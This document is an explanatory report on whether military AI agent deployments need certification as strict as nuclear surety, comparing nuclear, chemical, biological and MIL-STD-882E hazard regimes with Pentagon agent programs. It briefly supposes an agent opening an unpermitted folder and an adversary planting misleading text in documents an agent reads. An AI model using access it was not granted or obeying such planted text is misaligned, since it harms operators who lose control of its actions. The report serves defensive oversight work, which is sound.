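# Deciding which military AI agent deployments warrant surety-grade certification

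## Military AI agents and the four nuclear surety standards

Nuclear surety is the US term for the combined safety, security and control measures that prevent accidental, unauthorized or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons. Before a unit conducts nuclear operations, its military department must certify the equipment, software, people, procedures and organizations involved, and must keep evaluating them while the weapon system is in service. This regime applies to a small, clearly defined class of weapons. Conventional munitions come under lighter, graded rules.

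AI agents are much newer to the armed forces. An AI agent uses an AI model and tools to pursue a goal over several steps: it looks something up, picks the next step, carries it out and checks the result. In 2026 the US military opened agent-building to its whole workforce, and these agents range from ones that fill in forms to ones that prepare options for commanders choosing targets.

Suppose a Pentagon office has a list of military AI agents and must decide which of them, if any, need surety-grade certification. Such certification is as strict as the approval required for nuclear weapons, which is the military's strictest level of approval. The office first needs to know what counts as one entry on the list and what the nuclear standards require.

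### What one entry on the list is

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a maintenance battalion runs an agent that keeps spare parts in stock. Each morning the agent reads the battalion's supply records, works out which parts will run short and orders them through the supply system. A clerk reviews the orders the next day.

A permission is an action that the agent's operators allow it to take, such as filing an order or reading the records. An affordance is a resource or system that the agent can reach, whether or not anyone wants it to. Examples include the supply database, the network it sits on, and perhaps a shared folder next to the database where somebody keeps the battalion's movement schedule. If the agent's account can open that folder, the folder is an affordance even though the battalion never gave the agent permission to open the schedule, and only the agent's good conduct prevents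 it from doing so.

A deployment is one agent in one setting, including its model, tools, permissions, network, users and mission. This is the right unit for the office's list, because the office can learn very little from the name of the model or vendor. The parts agent becomes a different deployment if it is moved to a network that handles ammunition in wartime, or if someone lets it place large orders before the clerk has reviewed them, even if the model stays the same.

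The reading half of the battalion's arrangement also carries risk, because an agent that can only read can still produce something more sensitive than anything it read. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a similar hypothetical from Garrett Lee, who runs public sector sales for a Broadcom security unit. An organization gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment information, each under proper controls. Someone then asks which units will probably struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer is an assessment of military weakness that no single document contained. Lee has security products to sell and described no real case, but his scenario doesn't require any unusual capability.

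An agent's permissions also change over time. Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks and also conducts attacks, began building agents in April 2026 for a few roles, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. By October it was planning an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, says his staff ask of each task whether the agent can do it alone or a human should check, and they widen the agent's autonomy as it proves itself. For now, he says, a human checks all of the work. On the definition above, each widening creates a new deployment. Eubank described the process as "happening daily and weekly", so a list compiled once a year would be out of date by the time it was printed.

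### What the US military has fielded by late 2026

The largest population of agents is on GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Pentagon gives its staff commercial AI tools. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for unclassified work. (The department now styles itself the Department of War under an executive order, though a formal change of name needs an act of Congress, so both names turn up in its documents.)

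Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that the department had only 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). GenAI.mil passed one million unique users within two months (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*) and reached 1.7 million by about the start of July, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The newest count, reported on 24 September and attributed to a top defense official, is more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

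These numbers all come from the department, but they do not all measure the same thing. Michael also said in June that 1.5 million of 3.5 million personnel were using AI every day. Later that month, the Department of War (2026) reported that just over 1.6 million people had ever used GenAI.mil. Both figures are unlikely to be right, and the daily figure seems to be a loose statement of the cumulative total. The September figure covers a single week, so if it is accurate, the total number of people who have tried the platform must be even larger.

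For the office deciding which agents need certification, the number of agents matters more than the number of users, but it is less well documented. On 10 March 2026, Google added Agent Designer, which lets civilian and military personnel build custom agents for unclassified work (Kelly, *Gemini for Government*, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports that Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said on 23 April that staff had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks. Around the end of June, the chief digital and AI officer was still saying "more than 100,000", while a department notice from the same days gave the figure as "hundreds of thousands".

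The totals also don't separate agents that people rely on from agents that somebody built once and forgot. During Operation Epic Fury, the US war with Iran, engineers on the operations floor of US Transportation Command built roughly 33 apps in two weeks, and about half were still in use by the autumn. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) reports this from a DefenseScoop interview and notes that it rests on one official's account. Specialists built those apps to order for a command at war, so the share still in use is probably lower among agents that office staff made for themselves, though nobody has published a figure.

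It is also doubtful how many of the 100,000 are agents as defined above. In September an official complained to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that GenAI.mil had no API access, so other software could not call the models directly, and added, "I can't build agents." Yet in July a task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents on the platform. The most likely explanation is that much of what the Pentagon counts as an agent is a chat assistant with saved instructions and some documents attached. The Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, is roughly this kind of tool. It answers questions from a fixed body of approved guidance but takes no further action, such as filing orders.

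That could change without anyone building a new agent. When ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the platform on 31 August, the department described the core of ChatGPT Mil as chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, "with additional features sequenced over time". The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* repeats that line. In June the department also began feeding data from GAMECHANGER, its search engine for policy documents, into the platform's AI tools, starting with Gemini. A change like that can widen the affordances of many deployments at once.

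Agent Network is a much smaller program with far more at stake. The Pentagon announced it on 25 June 2026 as the second of seven "pace-setting projects" under a strategy for faster AI adoption. Its digital and AI office leads the work with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The project builds on command-and-control software from Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, the military's main platform for combining battlefield data. A smaller firm, Lumbra, supplies the software that coordinates the agents. MeriTalk reports that the first uses are in military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that the department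 wants one common network so units don't have to build stand-alone tools.

The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision. As described, the agents have permission to read, analyze and recommend, but not to fire. Their work still informs lethal decisions, and the list of permissions doesn't show how much the options they present influence a commander who has only seconds to decide.

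Vincent reported on 11 September that the Pentagon uses frontier models from private companies on classified networks and in unclassified tools, with different suppliers and security levels for each. The classified side had relied heavily on Anthropic until a dispute between the company and the department over contract terms that would have limited uses in mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors, that all of the Maven work had moved months before, and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. Maven users now have models from OpenAI and xAI. This is awkward for the office because a deployment includes its model, so every deployment that switched became a new one within a few months, with the same users and mission.

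There is a wider set of AI projects beyond these programs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, counted more than 300 in a review published on 14 October. Many are not agents, and some of the agents come from small teams in the field. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force built one with soldiers of the Army's 101st Airborne Division while working out of a tent at Fort Campbell. The task force's leader says the agent cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. In November the digital and AI office, which comes closest to being the Pentagon's holder of the imagined list, became the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its programs continue unchanged.

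### The four surety standards

The nuclear side of the comparison is far tidier. Its governing text is DoD Instruction 3150.02, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), in force since 17 December 2024. It rests on four standards, and in plain words they come to this:

1. A nuclear weapon that is in an accident or incident, or that a crew jettisons in an emergency, must not produce a nuclear yield.
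2. Nobody may deliberately pre-arm, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon, except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority. (Pre-arming sets a weapon up so that a later step, such as release, starts the sequence towards detonation.)
3. None of those steps may happen inadvertently, either in normal conditions or in any abnormal conditions that are credible.
4. Nobody may gain unauthorized access to a weapon, or take unauthorized actions by physical or digital means, where the result could be the loss of the weapon or any of those same steps without authority.

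The standards require positive measures, which are design features, rules or procedures that exist expressly to prevent a named bad outcome. Trusting people or machines to behave is not a positive measure. In the battalion's case, removing the agent's access to the movement schedule would be one.

The instruction's glossary defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an undesired event, and adds that the word does not imply absolute assurance. Even the strictest approval the US military has therefore does not guarantee zero risk, and any comparison with AI agents should use its actual requirements.

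The 2024 revision is clearest in the fourth standard, the only one that mentions digital means. The glossary defines these broadly, as methods of logical access to information technology, operational technology and their interfaces, including hardware, firmware and software. Deborah Rosenblum, then a senior acquisition official, said in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not substantively changed since 1960. The department revised them because it is replacing Cold War weapon systems with new ones that increasingly depend on digital technology, which brings cyber vulnerabilities.

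That standard covers unauthorized actions as well as unauthorized access. Elsewhere in the glossary, unauthorized access still means being physically close enough to a weapon to tamper with it, which excludes a remote intruder. But a remote intruder falls within the standard by taking an unauthorized digital action that may lead to the loss, arming or launch of a weapon. The test is what the action could cause, regardless of where the intruder is, and the wording leaves open whether a person or a program carries it out.

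Under paragraph 1.3 of the instruction, changes to the standards take effect only after the department publishes implementing rules and the military services revise their own. The existing rules hold until then. The instruction's references list the 2014 edition, as amended, of the manual that spells out the certification process. The instruction, signed in December 2024, therefore establishes what the fourth standard is to cover but leaves it to later documents to set when units must start following it.

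### What certification covers

Under paragraph 1.2.i, procedures, personnel, equipment, software, facilities and organizations must all pass a formal process before anyone conducts nuclear operations. The military department in charge, such as the Air Force or the Navy, must determine that each can safely perform its assigned nuclear functions. The "nuclear weapon system" they serve includes the weapon, the means of delivering it, the support equipment and the vehicles specific to its transport.

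Nuclear surety also covers personnel in nuclear operations, who are trained and continuously evaluated for reliability. People with access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets that includes scenarios for bypassing a weapon's protections, may not serve on a two-person team that could reach a weapon. This rule is a good example of a positive measure because it keeps the knowledge and the opportunity apart, however trustworthy the person is.

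Certification must also be maintained. The services evaluate their systems against the four standards throughout the life cycle, conduct safety studies and inspect every nuclear-certified unit. When a unit fails an inspection, the responsible assistant secretary must be notified within 24 hours of the formal debrief. That assistant secretary also prepares annual surety reports for the President or Congress. An under secretary must approve the safety rules for each system.

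Surety, security approval and testing are easily confused in discussions of AI. Surety is the full set of measures for preventing a short list of forbidden outcomes involving a weapon, and surety certification is the formal finding that people, machines and organizations can do their work within those measures. Security approval, which in the US usually takes the form of an authority to operate, is a decision that an information system protects its data and connections well enough to be used. Testing produces evidence about how a system behaves under conditions the testers chose, but it does not itself constitute approval.

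The AI products now in service have mostly been through the second and third of these. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil after months of security testing. It cleared Impact Level 5, which *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes as the highest authorization for environments that hold sensitive unclassified data. That authorization covers the environment and does not settle which permissions a sergeant may give a custom agent inside it. The department has promised testing, operational evaluation and oversight for Agent Network, but its announcement does not mention certification. In the nuclear program, testing feeds into certification, and a separate official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is responsible for part of the testing and reports independently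 on how the systems would survive in realistic conditions.

The GAO review shows that AI projects can be loosely controlled once they are fielded. The Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI encourage continuous monitoring, but they come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished that memo from a binding instruction. The GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, some at an early stage. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after it was fielded.

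## Why nuclear weapons can be certified as a class

Officials in the nuclear program rarely have to argue about what their rules cover, because a warhead remains a nuclear weapon whether it is in storage, on a truck or mounted on an aircraft. Officials who keep a list of AI agents have a harder job, because changing a setting can turn an agent that handles a battalion's parts into a different deployment.

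Nuclear weapons form a bounded class. Any competent person can decide before an operation starts whether an item belongs to it, and the answer holds until somebody with authority changes it. "Risky military software" is not a bounded class, because two careful officers would list different items.

Six properties make nuclear weapons suited to a single strict certification regime. The harm they can cause is catastrophic and irreversible, there are few of them, each one is identifiable and in custody, only one authority can lawfully release them, their design changes slowly, and their owner is willing to pay. Some of these properties matter more than others, and the best way to tell which is to look at cases that lack one of them.

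### Catastrophic harm and the numbers attached to it

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, justifies special treatment by the weapons' destructive power and the possible consequences of an accident or an unauthorized act. Without that potential for catastrophe, the weapons' other properties don't trigger certification. For example, the Air Force's full-scale practice bombs and training re-entry vehicles copy the real items and belong to the same owner, but they can't produce a nuclear explosion. They need no nuclear safety design certification under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023).

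Designers work to explicit limits on the chance of an accidental detonation. The limits date from 1968, and engineers still call them the Walske criteria, after Carl Walske, who then chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon to the Atomic Energy Commission. The handbook chapter confirms the figures, though it doesn't date them:

- In normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime.
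- In an accident or other abnormal conditions, it must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure.
- If the high explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

The United States had 3,748 warheads in September 2023. If each warhead were at the limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of detonating by accident in normal conditions during its lifetime, the chance that any of them would do so would be about one in 270,000.

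The first two limits apply only until the weapon receives its enabling signals, and they loosen as the weapon nears its intended use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) sets the limit at one in 10,000 for a warhead after launch but before the final arming signal. The figures also cover only malfunctioning components, not the chance that a person deliberately does something forbidden. For people, the Air Force counts acts instead of estimating odds. Its design manual requires that no two independent human errors or unauthorized acts be enough to authorize, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon. The manual does set odds for equipment faults, and the strictest limit, for the inadvertent programmed launch of a ground-based missile, is one in a trillion per missile over the system's lifetime.

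Designers can work with such numbers because a document called the stockpile-to-target sequence describes the conditions a weapon may meet from storage to use. Normal conditions might include a drop of up to two inches in a shipping container, while abnormal ones might include an aircraft crash, a lightning strike, a fire or a bullet impact.

The safety of modern weapons comes mostly from passive parts. A barrier encloses the components essential to detonation and keeps out stray electrical energy. Power can pass through the barrier only by way of two switches called stronglinks, each of which opens only to its own pattern of long and short pulses. Any other pattern locks the switch. The weapon does not store the pattern for the first switch, so a person has to enter it. The second switch responds to sensors that recognize the weapon's expected flight path. In a fire hot enough to destroy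 the barrier, a component called a weaklink fails first and leaves the weapon inert.

Suppose each of two safeguards fails once in a thousand accidents. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million accidents. Engineers can use this reasoning to argue for failure rates too low to observe directly. The two stronglinks use different patterns because a flaw common to both would invalidate the calculation.

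The Energy Department is even blunter than the Pentagon about the limits of such assurance. Its *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2015) states that "prevent" and "ensure" imply "an absolute assurance, which cannot be guaranteed". The aim is to make the specified consequences as unlikely as reasonably practicable. The department's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2009) had gone further and called absolute assurance "rarely achievable". The department replaced the 2015 order in 2024, but its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) still includes the statement about "prevent".

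The office therefore can't excuse AI agents from strict certification just because nobody can guarantee how they will behave. For a warhead, though, engineers can defensibly quantify part of the remaining uncertainty.

### Few items, each in someone's custody

Nuclear weapons can be certified as a class even when there are many of them. The US surety standards already applied in 1967, when the stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads, more than eight times the 2023 figure. A small stockpile makes certification cheaper but isn't necessary. Certification does require that the number of weapons grow only when the owner decides to build another.

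Custody is harder to do without. The Department of Defense defines it as responsibility for controlling access to a weapon and its transfer and movement. Couriers sign receipts when a weapon changes hands in transit. At least two authorized people, each able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step, must normally be present at any operation. Custody also supports the rule that only the President can release a nuclear weapon. In NATO countries, where allied units may deliver American weapons, the US custodial unit keeps each weapon until a valid control order arrives, even in war, and any use without such an order is unauthorized by definition.

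The US military has tried surety programs for other dangerous materials, starting with chemical weapons. The Army's chemical surety program covered nerve and blister agents and used much of the nuclear model, including reliability screening for staff and regular inspections. Two accidents most likely prompted it. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah after a nerve agent test at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground, and in July 1969 a sarin leak at a US depot on Okinawa exposed about two dozen people. The model fitted fairly well because most chemical munitions sat in guarded depots where staff could count them, and no soldier had authority to use them on his own initiative. The program shrank along with the stockpile. The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, which left mainly small quantities for research and defense.

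Biological surety fitted much less well. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, prompted it. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had sent them, though he died in 2008 before any trial. In the years after the attacks, the Pentagon introduced reliability screening for people who handled the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Army set out a full program in Army Regulation 50-1, *Biological Surety*, in July 2008.

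Early in 2009 the Fort Detrick institute suspended most of its work on these agents to count its stocks. Staff found more than 9,200 vials that weren't in the institute's records. Poor bookkeeping was partly to blame, but the material itself is hard to count. Unlike warheads, bacteria can multiply from a trace, so an exact count of vials doesn't establish how much material there is or who has some. The program also lacked a single source of release. Laboratory staff use pathogens every working day, so no presidential order separates proper use from misuse. The program had to rely heavily on judging people's character, which had already been the problem with the alleged sender of the letters.

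The government later defined a smaller class within the large one. Executive Order 13546, signed in July 2010, called for officials to rank the listed pathogens and toxins by risk. The rules that followed in 2012 apply the strictest security measures to a subset called Tier 1, which includes the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola and smallpox viruses. So a surety program can exist for items that are hard to count and that many people may use, but it controls them less tightly and faces strong pressure to reserve the strictest measures for the few worst cases.

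### Lines inside the nuclear regime

Nuclear certification requirements vary by equipment. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires design certification for equipment that has direct physical or electrical contact with a weapon or one of its critical components. It also requires certification for anything whose failure could stop operators from monitoring a weapon or commanding it into a safe state. When the category is unclear, the Air Force's weapon safety division decides.

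Ordinary pliers, wrenches and screwdrivers don't need nuclear certification. Neither do multimeters, unless they connect directly to a weapon or to certified equipment. A truck can get a new radio, bedliner or camper shell without a formal review. Some commercial trucks and tie-down straps already count as certified if they are unmodified and used as intended. The maintenance supervisor and the wing's safety office can together approve a minor modification on the spot if they decide it doesn't affect nuclear surety.

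The Air Force found the ordinary military risk scale, which runs from low to high, inadequate for nuclear consequences. It added "very high", "extreme" and "existential" above "high", and those risks go up to the Pentagon, which identifies who may accept them.

Software is a good test of whether slow design change is necessary, because software can change every day. The Department of the Air Force slows those changes where they could affect safety. Its *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) applies to software that could affect a critical signal, meaning one that helps to ready a weapon for use or make it safe, and classes such components as nuclear-critical. A component that only relays an encrypted signal, and cannot read it or usefully alter it, has no safety impact.

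Developers may not use continuous delivery, the automated release of frequent small updates, for nuclear-critical software. No software in the system may rewrite its own instructions. Developers may update the rest of the system often if they keep it separate from the critical part and data flows only outward from the critical part. The software therefore changes slowly partly because the owner requires it, and the owner can limit that requirement to the components where a mistake would be worst.

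Independent analysis of this software has two main levels. At the lower level, an outside team checks that the software meets its nuclear safety requirements. At the higher level, the team also looks for deliberate sabotage and for any unintended action that could violate nuclear safety. At both levels, the team must be independent of the developer in management, finances and technical work. The developer must wait at least three years before hiring a former team member for the same program. At the end, the team should rebuild the software and compare it bit by bit with the developer's delivered version. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), the Air Force was rewriting this manual in June 2025 and expected to publish the new edition that year, so details may have changed.

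The manual exempts aircraft mission-planning software from nuclear safety design certification because the operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. By the same reasoning, an agent that only proposes targets would be exempt as long as a person entered the result. That seems too generous, because an operator who copies a suggested target under time pressure contributes much less intent than one who chose it, even though both make the same keystrokes.

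### The 2007 flight from Minot to Barksdale

A regime with clear categories still fails if people are wrong about which category an item belongs to. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The missiles were on their way to retirement, and all twelve should have carried dummy warheads. Six carried nuclear warheads because the crew had collected a rack of missiles whose warheads nobody had yet removed.

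Several people should have caught the mistake, starting with the crew that took the missiles out of storage. One of the fliers checked only the missiles under one wing, which were the dummies. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require. It flew to Barksdale on 30 August and sat there for hours before airmen noticed the warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody responsible for the six warheads knew that they had left storage.

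The warheads' built-in safeguards did not depend on anyone knowing the warheads were aboard. A stronglink stays locked even if the crew thinks the missile is a dummy. Guards, custody receipts and the two-person rule work only after someone has recognized a weapon as nuclear, and all of them were missing on that flight. Before a flight test, the Department of Defense requires staff to confirm that the test unit contains no real warhead, using tamper-evident seals, built-in physical or electrical differences, and radiation measurements.

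The flight also shows how safeguards can weaken when an owner stops paying attention. A Defense Science Board task force led by retired Air Force general Larry Welch reported in 2008 that the military's focus on its nuclear mission had declined markedly since the Cold War. The written rules were still strict, but the airmen had replaced some with informal habits. The Air Force disciplined dozens of people and in 2009 set up a new command for its nuclear bombers and missiles. Its 2020 surety instruction forbids storing nuclear and conventional munitions together, except during certain operations on the flight line or in aircraft shelters and in some cases with senior approval.

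The Army had a similar failure with anthrax. In May 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that Dugway had been sending laboratories samples that its staff believed to be dead, but some contained live spores. The samples were labeled as safe, so the recipients handled them that way.

### AI agents against the six properties

Most military AI agents cannot cause catastrophic, irreversible harm. The battalion's parts agent can waste money and leave trucks idle, but a clerk can usually cancel a bad order. Agent Network's options, however, could feed into a lethal decision, and an agent with a path into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that carry warnings and orders for nuclear forces, could do far worse. If an agent could create, alter or block one of the Air Force's critical signals, the existing nuclear software rules would cover it.

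Even for those deployments, nobody can yet write a credible counterpart to the one-in-a-billion requirement. An agent that reads whatever documents arrive has no stockpile-to-target sequence. An adversary can plant misleading text in one of those documents and create a condition that the designers never listed.

Pentagon staff reportedly built 100,000 agents this spring, more than three times the number of warheads at the Cold War peak. How that number grows is a bigger obstacle to certification than its size, because any clerk with access can build another agent, whereas only the government can add a warhead.

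For custody, an agent is more like a vial than a warhead. People can copy it, and its permissions can change while its name stays the same. Central hosting helps. GenAI.mil's administrators could in principle list every agent on the platform with the files and tools it can reach, which would be a better inventory than Fort Detrick had. They couldn't do the same for an agent that a task force built outside the platform for one unit. The Minot error would also be easier to make with agents, because a new data connection can take an agent across the line without anybody moving it.

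No single authority releases agents for use. Within the limits of the platform, whoever builds an agent largely decides what it may do. A strike still needs a commander's decision, but many other actions don't. The department could create a single authority for selected permissions by letting only one named official approve them. An agent using those permissions without approval would then be as clearly unauthorized as a bomber crew acting without a valid order.

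An agent's permissions and underlying model also change quickly. The Air Force's software rules show that an owner can freeze the parts that matter, and the department could likewise fix an agent's model version, tools and permissions until a new review. The review would be harder, because the nuclear rules call for software that runs reproducibly and source code that outsiders can easily read and audit. A large AI model consists mainly of billions of numerical weights that no reviewer can read in that way. Applied as written, the rules would probably keep such a model out of any nuclear-critical role.

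As for the owner's willingness to pay, the department has spent the past year trying to get AI tools to as many people as possible, as fast as possible. It is hard to imagine the department paying an independent team to examine in detail every assistant a clerk builds. It might well pay for a handful of deployments with a path to lethal force. It would also have to keep checking them years later, after they had become routine, which is when the checks stopped at Minot.

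## How conventional weapons are graded by hazard

The US military assesses the hazards of conventional weapons such as rifles, torpedoes and air-defense missiles before fielding them, though these weapons never go through nuclear certification. Engineers list what could go wrong with a weapon, estimate how bad and how likely each mishap would be, and spend more effort on the greater risks. Some risk always remains, and a named official must formally accept it. The larger the remaining risk, the more senior that official must be.

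This approach is worth studying for an office with a list of AI agents because it already covers a huge variety of equipment under one method and includes a way to grade software by how much control the software has.

### Severity, probability and the official who signs

The method comes from *MIL-STD-882E*, the Pentagon's standard practice for system safety, issued in May 2012 and amended in September 2023. Programs must now assess the hazards of autonomy and AI as part of the same process, according to AcqNotes, a reference site for acquisition staff.

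By 2024, a working group had found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E and was considering a revision F, according to slides from that year's conference of NDIA, a defense industry association. That revision doesn't seem to be in force yet. EverySpec, an online library of military specifications, lists the 2012 standard as active in its entry *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, still cites it.

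Gill's 2012 conference talk *MIL-STD-882E* set out the then-new edition's process in eight steps. A program documents its approach, identifies hazards, assesses the risk of each, chooses measures against them, reduces the risk, verifies the reduction, has someone accept the remaining risk, and manages that risk for the rest of the system's life.

Severity has four categories. The standard also counts environmental damage, which the table leaves out.

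| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

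Engineers then estimate how likely the mishap is during the life of an item. The levels are frequent, probable, occasional, remote and improbable, and the 2012 edition added "eliminated" for a hazard that no longer exists. An appendix suggests optional numbers, under which a frequent mishap has at least a one-in-ten chance of happening over the item's life and an improbable one has less than a one-in-a-million chance. The cutoff for "improbable" is a thousand times higher than the limit on accidental nuclear detonation in normal conditions.

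Combining severity with probability gives a risk level. A hazard that could kill someone is a high risk if the mishap is occasional or more likely, a serious risk if remote, and a medium risk if improbable. It can't rank as low unless engineers eliminate it.

The standard leaves the choice of who may accept a risk to the Pentagon's acquisition rules. Under those rules, a program manager may accept low and medium risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, may accept serious risks, and only the service's top acquisition official may accept high ones. A representative of the weapon's users must also agree to accept serious and high risks.

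### Grading software by its control

Engineers can estimate how often a bolt breaks by breaking a lot of bolts. Software does the same wrong thing whenever the same conditions arise, and nobody knows in advance how often they will arise. The standard gives this as a reason for treating software differently, in a passage quoted by LDRA, which sells software-testing tools: its reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". Engineers therefore replace the probability of failure with the degree of control that the software has. There are five control categories:

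- **Autonomous:** the software controls hazardous hardware, and nothing can reliably step in before a mishap.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the software controls the hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to step in. This category also covers a display that an operator must act on immediately to prevent a mishap.
- **Redundant fault tolerant:** the software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or it supplies information for critical decisions. Several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
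- **Influential:** the software supplies safety-related information that an operator uses, but the operator doesn't need to act on it to avoid a mishap.
- **No safety impact:** the software neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information.

Control and severity together give a software criticality index, which runs from 1, the most demanding, to 5. NDIA slides on software safety reproduce the matrix:

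| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the "level of rigor", the minimum amount of analysis and testing. At index 1 the program must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 it may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 it may also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires nothing more once safety engineers have confirmed that the software has no safety role.

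According to other NDIA slides, when a program leaves tasks unfinished, the index determines the hazard's risk level. An index of 1 means high risk, 2 serious, 3 medium and 4 low. The program manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

### One piece of targeting software, graded twice

Suppose a missile battery uses software that scans drone video and marks vehicles that look like enemy rocket launchers. The hazard is that the software marks a civilian truck and the battery destroys it. People would die, so the severity is catastrophic however the battery uses the software.

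At first the software only advises. An operator sees the marks, compares them with other sensors and intelligence, and chooses what to fire at. This puts the software in the "influential" category, which gets an index of 3 when the possible harm is catastrophic. At that index, the acquisition program analyzes the requirements and architecture and tests the software in depth. If it skips some of this work, it takes on a medium risk, which the program manager may accept.

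If the battery instead lets the software choose a vehicle and launch without human approval, and nobody can step in, the software is autonomous and the index is 1. The program must then do a full analysis, down to the code. If it doesn't, only the service's top acquisition official can accept the risk. The software may be identical in both versions. The matrix grades what the battery allows the software to do, so it is a good fit for the office's list of deployments.

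In an intermediate version, the software launches after twenty seconds unless the operator stops it. This is semi-autonomous control. If a mistake could kill someone, the hazard is catastrophic and the index is still 1, so the operator's veto doesn't reduce the analysis required. If the worst outcome is a serious injury, the veto moves the index from 1 to 2, which requires somewhat less analysis.

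The advisory version counts as influential because the operator has other ways to tell a launcher from a truck. If the other sensors fail, or the enemy is firing and there are only seconds to decide, the operator is relying on the screen alone. The software then supplies information for a critical decision and, unless there are several independent safeguards, belongs with semi-autonomous control at index 1, even if nobody has changed it. A grade given to a target-recommending agent in a quiet headquarters may therefore be wrong in wartime.

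The matrix's highest severity category starts at one death or a $10 million loss, so a strike on the wrong truck and the destruction of a city get the same severity rating. The Air Force had to add risk levels above "high" for its nuclear work for much the same reason. The office can use the matrix to identify agents that need careful engineering, but not to decide which of those agents need surety-grade certification.

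The other limit is that index 1, like the nuclear software rules, assumes code that engineers can read, which rules out the weights of a large AI model. The standard offers little help with alternatives. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), which proposes that military programs borrow a car-safety standard, notes that MIL-STD-882E provides a general method but does little to define specific ways to reduce risks of different levels. A program with an AI model at index 1 could analyze and test everything around the model and still have to ask someone to accept a high risk.

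### Fuzes, safety boards and stolen weapons

Other conventional regimes are narrower, and some set numerical limits. MIL-STD-1316 governs fuzes, the devices that set off a munition's explosive. Before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence, the chance that a fuze arms or fires must not exceed one in a million. From then until the munition is a safe distance away, the chance that the fuze arms too early must not exceed one in a thousand.

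A fuze must also have at least two independent safety features, each released by a different physical force. In an artillery shell, the jolt of firing can release one and the spin in flight the other. Dropping the shell from a truck might produce the jolt but not the spin. The stronglinks in a nuclear warhead work on a similar principle.

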